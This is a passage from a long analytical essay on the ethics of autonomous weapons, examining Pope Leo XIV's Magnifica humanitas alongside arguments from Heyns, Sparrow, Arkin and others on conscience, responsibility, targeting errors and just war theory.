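Verification is also harder. Inspectors can count missiles and monitor uranium, but a drone's ability to choose targets lies in its software, which an army could install after the inspectors had left. Abi Ghanem and Saldi expected an arms race in robotic weapons to be "faster and much less controllable" than the nuclear one. They offered this as a reason to act early, but it is also a reason to doubt that states would trust one another to keep a ban. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear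 weapons, which the Holy See was among the first to ratify.

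## Why would it be wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

If the objection applies even when a weapon kills one enemy soldier and harms nobody else, it cannot depend on the number of dead. It has to show that the machine's part in the choice is wrong in itself. Leo XIV argues for this in two widely separated paragraphs of *Magnifica humanitas*. In paragraph 198 he describes what moral judgment requires, and in paragraph 99, part of which he quoted to the researchers in October, he describes what machines lack. Together they give the following argument:

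1. Moral judgment is more than calculation. It takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
2. AI systems have none of these. They have no body and no experiences, they feel neither joy nor pain, and they do not know from within what love or responsibility means.
3. So AI systems cannot make moral judgments.
4. A decision to kill, or any other decision that nobody can undo, calls for moral judgment about that particular case.
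5. So nobody may entrust such a decision to an AI system.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, that each decision to kill calls for moral judgment, which Leo never quite states. A defender of autonomous weapons can agree that machines have no conscience but deny that every strike needs one. Once a commander has lawfully decided to attack an armoured column, a weapon may only need to recognise the tanks accurately to find them.

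Leo presumably singles out irreversible decisions because people can correct most other mistakes, such as a wrongly refused benefit claim. But his wording covers more than he can have intended. An implanted defibrillator decides by itself when to shock a failing heart, and the patient may die if it gets this wrong. Few people object, because the device exists to save someone who agreed to it. A weapon is different because its makers mean it to kill people who haven't agreed to it. The argument is therefore more convincing if the fourth step covers only decisions to kill or harm someone.

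### Which steps need religious belief?

Catholics and atheists can both accept most of this argument, though for different reasons. The Second Vatican Council described conscience as a person's innermost core, where he is alone with God. A secular reader can take conscience to mean the ability to see that an act would be wrong and hold back. Christians recognise every human being as a person because they believe God made each one in his image. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant argued from reason alone that we have a similar duty never to treat people merely as means to our ends.

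In the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), American bishops argue on openly religious grounds that judgments over life and death must stay with living consciences. They cite a psalm in which God gives the earth to the children of Adam, probably meaning that human beings hold this authority in trust and may not pass it on. A non-believer has no reason to accept that, but the argument does not depend on it.

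Religious belief matters most to Leo's argument when it concerns future machines. Catholic doctrine holds that God creates each human soul directly, so a Catholic can be confident that no engineer will ever build a machine with a conscience. Without that doctrine, the claim that machines lack a conscience is only about today's machines, and it could stop being true.

### Dignity and the need for a human decision

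Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, defended a similar view without theology. In 2013, as the independent expert on unlawful killings, he reported to the United Nations Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robots. He asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let these machines decide whom to kill and when, whether enemy fighters or civilians, even if they could obey humanitarian law and would save lives on average. He thought that if it was, no level of technical skill could justify using them.

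Heyns argued that a human being somewhere has to make the decision to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not hold the power of life and death over people. A machine that kills a person has no life of its own to risk. He also reported the complaint that autonomous weapons treat people as "vermin", which he said brought to mind a mechanised pesticide.

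Leo's best argument concerns mercy. Engineers might build a machine that always meets the minimum the law expects of a soldier, but it could not exceed that minimum, as people sometimes do. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote that he chose not to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers. The law allowed Orwell to fire, but he held back because the man was so visibly a fellow creature, which is close to what Leo means by recognising the other as a person. Still, the man had no right to be spared, and he may have killed one of Orwell's comrades the next day. A machine in Orwell's place would have deprived the man of a chance of mercy, which is a real loss, but less serious than violating his rights.

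Soldiers' consciences also restrain the people who give them orders. In August 1991 members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Heyns repeated the observation that robots do not question their commanders. This means robots do not stage coups, but it also means that a government that wants to fire on its own people would no longer need to find soldiers willing to do it.

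Another of Heyns's arguments is weak. He suggested that the leaders who founded the United Nations after the Second World War did so partly because they had made the central military decisions themselves and felt the consequences. That may be true, but human beings also made the decisions that started both world wars, and some of those founders had approved the bombing of cities.

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher on whose work Heyns drew, turned the moral point into a legal one in 2012. He argued that the rule against excessive civilian harm requires a human being to weigh the lives at stake against the military aim, and sets no fixed value on a life. If nobody does this weighing, the death is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. Asaro meant by "arbitrary" that nobody capable of giving reasons had considered whether this person should die. A killing can be arbitrary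 in this sense even if the software applies the same test every time and is more consistent than a frightened young soldier.

Asaro compared the decision to kill with a trial. Defendants would have good reason to object if a computer convicted them, even if computers reached correct verdicts more often than judges, because due process includes the right to put one's case to someone who can understand it. Asaro thought that if a machine were better than people at telling fighters from civilians, armies should use it to advise a person. This answers part of the claim that machines could spare civilians, but only if the person really considers the advice.

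War is not much like a trial, however. An enemy soldier gets no hearing, and the law allows others to kill him because he belongs to the opposing forces, regardless of what he has done. Heyns's comparison of a line umpire in sport with a judge is more useful. A machine can call a ball in or out because that is a question of fact. Recognising a radar is similar, while accepting a surrender or weighing the danger to bystanders is closer to a judge's work. The case for a human decision is therefore much stronger when the target is a person than when it is equipment with no people nearby.

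### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) shared the common aversion to autonomous weapons but found the existing philosophical arguments against them inadequate. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, they tried to supply a better one. Five years earlier, Bradley Strawser had defended another kind of military robot, arguing that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft when doing so protects their own soldiers without making the fight less just.

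They first claimed that nobody can write morality down as a complete list of rules. People who judge well test their principles against particular cases and revise both. They notice that a fact matters morally before they have a rule about it, and they can imagine how an act would feel to someone else. The three authors argued that a robot cannot do these things, so it cannot reproduce human moral judgment.

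They then argued that even if they were wrong, and a robot could match or improve on every choice a good soldier would make, it still would not act for the right reasons. A soldier might enlist because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. Even if he follows every rule and shoots only lawful targets, the same people a decent soldier would have shot, most of us think there is something wrong with what he does, and would not want an army to recruit him. A robot does not hate anyone, but it has no reasons of its own, so it does not act from a wish to protect the innocent or end the war either.

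This argument has roots in Leo's own tradition. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, held that a just war requires a right intention as well as a just cause, and Augustine had condemned the love of violence and the lust for power in war. But Purves and colleagues showed at most that a robot's killings would be deficient in one respect, which is a weaker conclusion than Leo's. Armies accept recruits with mixed motives when they need them, and this deficiency might also be worth accepting if robots saved many lives. Lacking good motives also seems less bad than having vicious ones, and a hateful soldier disturbs us partly because we fear what he will do when nobody is watching.

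### Missiles and mines have no conscience either

Armies already kill with weapons that cannot think, such as cruise missiles and landmines. A defender of autonomous weapons can therefore ask why lacking a conscience or reasons for killing should count against a weapon that merely aims better.

With a missile, an officer selects the building before the launch, so someone with a conscience makes the choice. A mine's victim is whoever happens to step on it, so nobody chooses who is killed. Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept the comparison with mines and condemn both, and Heyns did say in his United Nations report that concern about giving machines power over life was among the reasons states banned landmines. It cannot have been a leading reason, because the 1997 treaty opens with the suffering of civilians, especially children, and bans only mines meant for people. Anti-tank mines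 remain legal, even though nobody chooses the crews they kill either.

Artillery is a harder case for the principle. A gunner who shells a wood full of enemy troops doesn't know who they are, and nobody has considered any of them individually. Few people who accept war think this is wrong in itself. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to search the same wood for tanks may know as much as the gunner does about the people she is about to kill.

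One difference is that nothing remains to be decided once a shell is in the air, whereas an autonomous weapon's software still chooses which vehicle to attack, or whether to attack at all, when the weapon arrives.

How much this difference matters depends on whether the machine is the killer or only the means. *Robots and Respect* (2016), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, centers on this question. Sparrow argued that combatants owe even their enemies a kind of respect, which requires some relation between killer and victim. That relation is missing if the robot does the killing, but it may survive if a soldier kills by means of the robot. Whether the method is disrespectful then depends largely on convention, as does what counts as insulting a corpse. Sparrow admitted that this makes the objection weaker than many critics had thought, but he still considered it strong enough to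 justify a ban.

Leo has less freedom here than Sparrow, because he told the same audience that machines are tools, not persons. If he is right, a human being always does the killing, since tools don't decide anything. Leo therefore cannot consistently complain that a machine has taken over a moral decision. He has to object that a person has killed someone without deciding whether the victim should die. This is probably the best version of his argument, because it places the fault in a human being, as Catholic teaching on sin does, and requires no theory about machine minds. It also makes the wrong a matter of degree, since the gunner has hardly thought about his victims either.

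Paragraph 198 raises the same difficulty. Leo writes that technology lowers the moral threshold of conflict when it makes attacks possible "without seeing the face of human beings". That is true of autonomous weapons, but also of bombers and submarines, which armed forces have used for more than a century.

### Is the victim any worse off?

A soldier loses his life whether a robot or a sniper kills him, and the robot may cause him less suffering. He will probably never learn what killed him. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, has argued along these lines that autonomous weapons threaten people's dignity no more than other weapons with the same effects.

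But we can wrong people without making them worse off. Suppose two prisoners are guilty of the same crime and die in the same way, but one had a fair trial and the other died because a clerk drew his name from a box. The second has a complaint that the first does not. Similarly, desecrating a grave wrongs the dead person without causing any pain. So a machine could wrong the soldier it kills. Defenders of the principle still have to explain why a soldier who may lawfully be killed without warning has a claim to have another human being make that choice.

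The living may be worse off too. Heyns expected that the prospect of death by robot could cause great anxiety, at least among civilians. People who live under piloted drones are also afraid, so this counts against autonomy in particular only if autonomous weapons would frighten them more, or differently. They might, because a villager can try to show a human observer that he is harmless, by waving or putting down his tools, but he has no idea what would make software classify him that way.

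### Is dignity too vague?

The most useful criticism of the appeal to dignity comes from Sharkey (2018), who was advising opponents of these weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, she described the various meanings that philosophers and lawyers have given the word. Dignity can mean a worth that every person has equally and can never lose, or a status that others can take away by humiliating someone. It is hard to see how any weapon could destroy dignity in the first sense, and many weapons already destroy it in the second, since a person who burns to death in a tank also dies without dignity.

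She agreed that autonomous weapons go against human dignity in several ways, but found that other weapons and technologies do too. She therefore advised campaigners to combine the dignity argument with doubts about whether the machines can comply with the law and with the danger that they will make war more likely.

Her advice is sound, but dignity can settle a hard case even if the idea is vague. Germany's constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the country's highest court relied on that clause to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. But under that law a minister would have given the order, which supports Sharkey's other point, that people can treat each other as objects without a machine.

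Leo can partly avoid the objection that human dignity is too vague. He believes in dignity and refers to it constantly, but the argument about conscience does not use it as a premise. Critics who raise the objection still have to say whether a decision to kill calls for moral judgment.

### Could a future machine judge morally?

The argument that nobody can write morality down as rules has become weaker since 2015, because engineers no longer have to write the rules. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They can discuss a moral dilemma at length, identify considerations that nobody listed for them, and change their answer when someone raises a good objection. We can't confidently say that software will never make the choices a good soldier would make.

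Leo can reply that good answers are not enough, because his claim in paragraph 99 is about experience. In his view, a machine that writes a moving paragraph about guilt has never felt any, and it would not be troubled afterwards if it killed the wrong man. The dispute is then about whether machines are conscious, for which there is no agreed test. A secular critic can say that if machines ever had experiences, the second step of Leo's argument would fail and the ban would lose this part of its justification.

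If a machine had a conscience and could understand what it means to take a life, it would be more like a soldier than a weapon. It might refuse to fight, and we would have to ask what right anyone had to build it for war and send it to its destruction. A government that wants a reliable weapon does not want a machine with moral objections. There is also a practical problem, whether or not machines can be conscious. Nobody knows how to check that a machine has good moral judgment, as opposed to giving good answers in tests, and checking it in battle would put lives at risk.

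### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Before he wrote about respect, Sparrow made a separate argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). Heyns cites it in his United Nations report, and discussions of the responsibility gap usually start with it. The gap arises when no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considered in turn each candidate who might be held responsible for the aircraft's attack.

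- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the aircraft could make mistakes. It has also learned from experience since it left them, so they could not have predicted this choice. To blame them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander.** She sent the aircraft, but she did not order the attack on the surrendering men. The more freedom the machine has to choose its targets, the less fair it is to hold her responsible for the choice.
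- **The machine.** Punishment only makes sense for someone who can suffer it, and the aircraft cannot.

Sparrow concluded that nobody would be responsible for a killing that a machine decided on. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because enemies and their families are owed at least that much, and that armies therefore may not use these weapons. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to cause terrible harm but cannot be fully responsible for it.

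Whether anyone can be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does depends on what "autonomous" means. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow separates a minimal sense, in which a weapon can do something significant without direct human oversight, from the strongest sense, in which it has free will and is responsible for its own acts. A weapon like the Harpy is autonomous only in the minimal sense. It does what its designers programmed it to do, so an officer who launches it near a hospital's radar has no excuse. A machine with free will could itself be blamed. Responsibility is missing only when a machine is too unpredictable for us to blame its users but too simple to be blamed itself. Modern AI that learns its behaviour from data may well fit that description.

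Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accepted that sometimes nobody would be to blame for an autonomous weapon's errors, but denied that this was a reason for a ban. They compared the weapons to bridges, which engineers design to withstand a certain load or flood. If a bridge collapses below that limit, investigators can look for the builder or inspector responsible. If an extraordinary flood sweeps it away, it may be nobody's fault, and we don't conclude that bridges are immoral. Regulators could similarly set a standard of reliability for autonomous weapons. Makers would be responsible for weapons that fell below it, and commanders for using weapons outside their limits. The remaining errors would be accidents. Simpson and Müller thought it was more important to ask whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly.

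This is a good reply to the claim that every death in war must have a culprit, since soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes that nobody could reasonably have avoided. But weapons differ from bridges in three ways. The public that accepts the risk of a collapse also gets to use the bridge, whereas the civilians near a target had no say in the standard and gain nothing from it. An engineer can measure floods over decades, while an enemy will be trying to deceive the weapon. And an autonomous weapon that bombs the wrong people is doing the kind of thing its makers built it to do, whereas a bridge is not meant to kill anyone.

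Legal responsibility is also hard to assign. Heyns considered extending command responsibility to machines. Under this doctrine, officers are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. He doubted that commanders would understand the software well enough to deserve criminal punishment. Victims would struggle to bring civil claims against manufacturers because they would usually have little money and have to sue in a foreign country. He suggested that armies could assign responsibility in advance or divide it among several people, and that states might have to answer for more of the harm.

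A state could and should pay compensation whether or not any individual was to blame, but that would not settle who did wrong. An army could also name an officer before every mission and punish her for whatever happened. That would satisfy a court, but she would be only a scapegoat if she could not have foreseen the attack.

### Why Leo rejects legal personhood for AI

Some writers have reconsidered holding the machine itself responsible, the option Sparrow dismissed most quickly. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes confuse civilians with combatants, and that engineers should therefore want them to understand human blame and respond to it. This is a reasonable proposal for training, since a machine that learns from criticism will be more useful than one that does not. But it does little for a bereaved father, who wants someone to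 acknowledge what they did to his daughter and will not find that in an improved targeting model.

Leo objects to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood partly for the sake of victims. In the English version that Catholic Culture quotes, he warned that doing so "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims "to confront a faceless entity".

Legal personhood means that an entity can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It does not imply having a soul, and companies have had it for centuries. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage they caused. In the kind of case Leo fears, a manufacturer might register its AI as a legal person with almost no money. The victim of an accident could sue the AI and win but collect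 nothing, while the people who designed and sold it kept their profits. Similarly, after an unlawful strike, a defence ministry could say that the weapon was responsible and had been withdrawn from service.

However, the example of companies also shows that personhood need not work this way. Legislators could require an AI to carry insurance and also keep its makers liable, and victims might then get their money sooner than through a long dispute over fault. Leo's warning is an argument against badly designed personhood more than against personhood itself. It also doesn't address whether an AI might deserve rights for its own sake. On that question he relies on paragraph 99, where he denies that these systems experience anything.

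The pope's position on personhood supports his demand about weapons. He refuses to treat the machine as someone who could take the blame, so only humans can be held responsible. AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), a report in Japanese, has him saying that the people who developed an AI agent should clearly bear responsibility for what it does. In the passage on personhood, he speaks only of "human responsibility". This broader wording suits war better, because developers seldom choose when and where to launch an attack.

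### Would traceable records be enough?

Leo is also less fatalistic about the responsibility gap than Sparrow was. Sparrow argued that blame cannot be assigned fairly, so the weapons must be given up. In the encyclical, Leo tells people to make sure that blame can be assigned. His first criterion in paragraph 199 is that the chain of responsibility be identifiable, and his first requirement in paragraph 200 is that investigators be able to reconstruct how a decision was made.

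Machines could meet this second requirement better than soldiers do. A soldier who has shot a civilian may lie, or misremember what happened in a few terrifying seconds. An autonomous weapon could store everything its cameras recorded, how it classified each object and with what confidence, the name of the officer who launched it, and the limits she set. Heyns pointed out in his United Nations report that such a digital trail might improve accountability. He suggested making recorders a condition of use, with a compulsory review of the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was. Reviewing every killing is important because armies otherwise tend to investigate only the deaths that someone complains about.

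Suppose investigators examine the record of one such death. They may learn that the officer ignored a warning about a school in the search area, and prosecutors can then use the record to try her. But they may instead find that a farmer was carrying a length of metal pipe, that the software classified it as a rocket launcher with high confidence, and that everyone involved followed the approved procedure. In that case, the complete record proves that nobody was at fault, and it still might not explain the error. A log can show which image went into a neural network and which label came out without showing why the network connected the two.

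Armies also classify this kind of information, and a record that only the attacker can read is of very little use to the victim's family. In October, Leo asked for independent supervision of AI and remedies for the people it harms. Without similar supervision of military records, investigators would work for the institution they were investigating.

Good records and open access would not answer the argument from conscience. Records help people judge a killing afterwards, but in paragraph 198 Leo demands that someone judge it before it happens. An army could publish a flawless account of how its weapon found, identified and killed a man, and name the officer who accepts full responsibility. If she never considered whether he should die, the army would have met the requirement about records but still done what Leo forbids.

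## Would it still be wrong if machines killed fewer civilians?

If a machine must never decide to kill because it has no conscience, better aim does not make its decision acceptable. That is hard to defend to a family living near a front line. If autonomous weapons hit the wrong house less often than human crews do, some of the people a state wants to protect would die because it refused on principle to use them.

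### Soldiers without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded, gave this objection its best-known form in 2010. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots would never behave perfectly in battle but could behave better than soldiers. His first reason is that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming fast has a second or two to choose between shooting what may be a family and risking his own life. A robot can wait until it is sure, because the army risks only losing a machine. It also doesn't feel fear, or anger after a friend's death.

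Arkin expected robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. He also thought they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new facts to what they already believe. He cited the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computers showed it climbing.

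Human soldiers do not set a high standard. Arkin relied on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted hitting or kicking civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of the debate, states that these respondents would not report him, which is slightly too strong because some may have been undecided.

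The survey is disturbing, but it does not show how often soldiers attack the wrong person, which we would need to know to compare them with machines. Some human weaknesses also save lives. Arkin repeats a famous claim from the Second World War that only 15% of the men in one group of 400 fired at the enemy, though 80% had the chance. Historians doubt the figure, but if it is even roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to kill, which a robot would not share, has spared many people.

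Arkin was more cautious than many who cite him. His prototype had run only in simulation, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written in about 2013, he said robots would outperform soldiers in obeying humanitarian law "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but opposed a ban as premature. He thought armies might have a moral duty to use the robots if they proved better than soldiers. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had taken a similar view of precision-guided bombs in cities, yet wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether they would protect civilians. In a later debate in Communications of the ACM, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he denied favouring such weapons and said his concern was that the present number of civilian deaths was unacceptable.

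Another defender of autonomous weapons, the international lawyer Heller (2023), argued that nearly every critique comes down to the complaint that the weapons are not human, while real human beings are biased, emotional and easily overwhelmed. He repeated the charge in a reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, which the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu co-wrote, argues that troops under fire from a house often call in an air strike, which may kill everyone inside and next door, whereas a robot that can enter the house needs far less explosive. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues only that states should not ban the weapons yet.

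Leo's principle allows some of these benefits. He objects to machines deciding to kill, but the argument from conscience doesn't rule out a machine deciding to hold fire. An army could require a person to choose every target and still let software block a shot at a hospital or at a man with his hands up. Arkin's design included such a component, which he called an "ethical governor". Leo's principle conflicts with protecting civilians if machines would choose targets better than people do.

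### What anyone knows about targeting errors

No army appears to have published error rates for autonomous weapons and human crews attacking similar targets in similar conditions. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, that even statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

The few attempts to measure human performance show how uncertain it is. For a 2017 investigation in the New York Times Magazine, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. Their figure is not an error rate either, since humanitarian law allows some attacks in which the attacker expects civilian deaths. But because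 the two rates for the same air war differ by a factor of more than 31, nobody can say with confidence how low a machine's rate would have to be to improve on the human one.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. These figures directly compare how well soldiers and software recognise objects in images, but they don't measure how well either decides whether to attack. Recognition software has also improved a great deal since then.

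The other figure comes from Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that the army had checked several hundred people whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants, and found that about 90% had links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The same officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI, and assessed the risks to civilians.

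Lavender was a decision-support system, so its figure does not measure how an autonomous weapon performs. A link to an armed group also does not always make someone a lawful target. Nobody has published how often analysts would have been wrong without the software.

Even a true accuracy figure can mislead, because most people in a war zone are not fighters. If a town has 10,000 adults and 100 of them are fighters, software that recognises 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 fighters and 99 civilians. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it classifies about 99% of the town's adults correctly, even though more than half the people it flags are civilians.

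Bo also points out that a test's accuracy rate describes how software performed on one sample of data, and that it may do worse in a new city or against an enemy who has changed tactics. Mistakes matter most for people who are wounded or surrendering, and many states accept that software still has trouble recognising them.

She also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate human errors from machine errors. Programmers choose what counts as suspicious, such as changing one's phone number often, and the software then influences the officer who reads its output. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the planes for missiles and its crews did not correct it. On the Vincennes, the crew made the mistake even though the computers had the correct information. Removing the person might have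 helped on the Vincennes, but the Patriot batteries needed a more sceptical one.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, the American government is still developing benchmarks for whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult military tasks, through a programme it funds called ASIMOV. In *Programmed to Obey*, a law article on these weapons, Shany (2025) takes no side on whether they outperform people, which is sensible for now. Arkin's prediction may come true, and may already have for narrow tasks such as finding a tank in a desert, but a state that defends autonomous weapons today as the humane choice is relying on a prediction that hasn't been confirmed.

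### Speed, and the fear of losing

Military planners have a separate argument for autonomous weapons, based on speed rather than civilian deaths. A cruise missile flying just above the sea may appear over a warship's horizon 25 kilometres away and hit about 80 seconds later. If 50 drones attack at once from several directions, no crew can examine and approve every shot. Arkin wrote that battle was already moving too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions, and cited the Phalanx naval gun and the Patriot as weapons that can already engage targets by themselves.

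A missile or drone has nobody inside, so a defender can shoot it down without deciding to kill anyone. Leo's standard of control allows automatic defences against them, provided the crew can tell an attacking missile from a passenger jet. The argument that machines act faster is harder to answer when the attackers are people. If an enemy sends hundreds of crewed vehicles across a border, weapons that pick their own targets might stop them sooner than officers choosing each target could.

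Jamming creates a similar pressure, because an army that loses the radio link to its drones can lose the drones too, unless they can carry on alone. Both sides in Ukraine have used a middle course, in which a pilot still chooses the target but software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres after the signal fails.

The most powerful argument for letting machines decide is that a side whose weapons wait for an officer may lose to one whose weapons react in a second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, therefore asks whether restraint by one state alone is ethical, since its citizens would suffer the consequences. Several governments act on this reasoning. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop. On the day the November talks opened, Le Poidevin (2026)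 reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners quoted by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* counted only about a dozen opponents, but these also included Israel. A treaty without these three countries would leave out some of the states with the most advanced weapons.

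Arkin recalls that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139. Armies kept using it for centuries. States have mostly obeyed the more recent ban on blinding lasers, but few generals badly wanted those, while a great many want autonomous weapons.

Leo's best reply is that he is asking all states to stop together. A state that fears losing has reason not to stop alone, but it also has reason to want a ban that its rivals obey, if it could check that they do. Poorer countries have further reason to want a ban, because most of them have no prospect of winning the race to build these weapons. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues from experience in the Global South that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build it or resist it.

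A state would still have to decide what to do if its enemies refused Leo's demand. Catholic teaching treats some acts as wrong whatever the other side does. The Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities and made no exception for a country about to be defeated. If Leo means his rule in the same way, a country under attack would have to accept a higher risk of defeat rather than let machines choose whom to kill. He has not said so plainly, and he has been able to avoid doing so by addressing all governments at once.

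### More accurate strikes, but more of them

Leo accepts that AI "can enhance the defense and protection of civilians", according to the National Catholic Reporter's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns*. The article suggests he may have had in mind technology like Ukraine's interceptor drones, which shoot down Russian drones aimed at cities. But Leo also says AI can lower the threshold for using force and shield people from responsibility.

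Leo writes in paragraph 197 of the encyclical that autonomous weapons are becoming so easy to deploy that war becomes more "feasible", which violates the principle of last resort. Strictly, nobody violates that principle until they use such a weapon too soon. But his concern is plausible because, as Archbishop Tomasi argued in 2014, leaders who lose no soldiers face less opposition at home when they go to war. António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric made the same connection in their August statement, which Silverman quotes as warning against weapons that "make it easier to wage war". The USCCB calls the result "conflict multiplication".

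The United States used remotely piloted drones to attack targets in Pakistan more than a hundred times in 2010 alone, although it was not at war with Pakistan and would hardly have sent troops there so often. Those drones had human crews, however, so the example supports a complaint about all weapons that are cheap and safe for their users. Body armour and long-range missiles also make war less dangerous for those who have them. Autonomy goes further by removing the need for crews. An air force with 500 trained pilots can fly only so many drones at once, whereas one whose drones choose their own targets is limited mainly by how many it can buy.

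The number of strikes matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose human crews carry out 100 strikes and hit the wrong target in 10, while autonomous weapons hit the wrong target in only 6 of every 100. If commanders ordered twice as many strikes because autonomous weapons are cheap and put no pilot at risk, 12 strikes would hit the wrong target instead of 10.

| | Strikes | Wrong targets | Right targets |
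|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Machines, same number of strikes | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| Machines, break-even | about 167 | 10 | 157 |
| Machines, twice as many strikes | 200 | 12 | 188 |

If human crews err in 10 of every 100 strikes and machines err in 6, the machines harm fewer civilians overall until commanders order about 167 strikes for every 100 they ordered before (100 × 10 ÷ 6). Beyond that, the machines harm more civilians, even though each strike is safer. If the machines erred only once in 100 strikes, the break-even point would rise to 1,000 strikes, ten times the old number.

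A defender of the machines can fairly object that the 200 strikes also hit 188 right targets instead of 90. If the army needed to hit only 90 to win, the machines could do that in about 96 strikes, with about 6 mistakes, and the war might end sooner. So the argument depends on whether commanders stop once they have achieved their aim, or look for more targets because they are able to attack them. Armies usually attack the clearest targets first, so the extra targets are also likely to be more doubtful, and the machines' error rate would then rise along with the number of strikes.

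Leo's third criterion in paragraph 199 concerns this danger to civilians. To meet it, a government would have to show what happened to the total number of civilians killed, not just the accuracy of each strike. But cheap weapons can also make war less likely if they help a small country deter an invasion. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is stronger.

### Is just war theory "outdated"?

Leo's claim that force must be a last resort comes from just war theory, but five paragraphs earlier, in paragraph 192, he calls that theory outdated. That sentence drew more attention than almost anything else in the encyclical.

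Just war theory goes back to Augustine in the fifth century. It sets conditions for starting a war, such as a just cause and the failure of peaceful alternatives. It also sets conditions for fighting one, above all that soldiers spare civilians and keep force in proportion. Leo writes that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war, and that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are better tools. But he makes his statement "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In a footnote, he notes that the Catechism allows military defence under rigorous conditions, and he warns against stretching that right to cover "preventive" attacks. CCJR (2026), a network of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, reprinted the paragraph with its footnote.

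Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares ‘just war’ theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026) reported that Leo had upended a teaching at least fifteen centuries old. This also troubled Catholic critics, especially because Leo belongs to a religious order named after Augustine. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* asks what the "rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI in paragraph 197 could be if the theory that used to supply them no longer applies. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative American opinion site, argues that Leo has put every part of the theory in doubt at the worst possible time, when AI is changing war faster than diplomats can respond.

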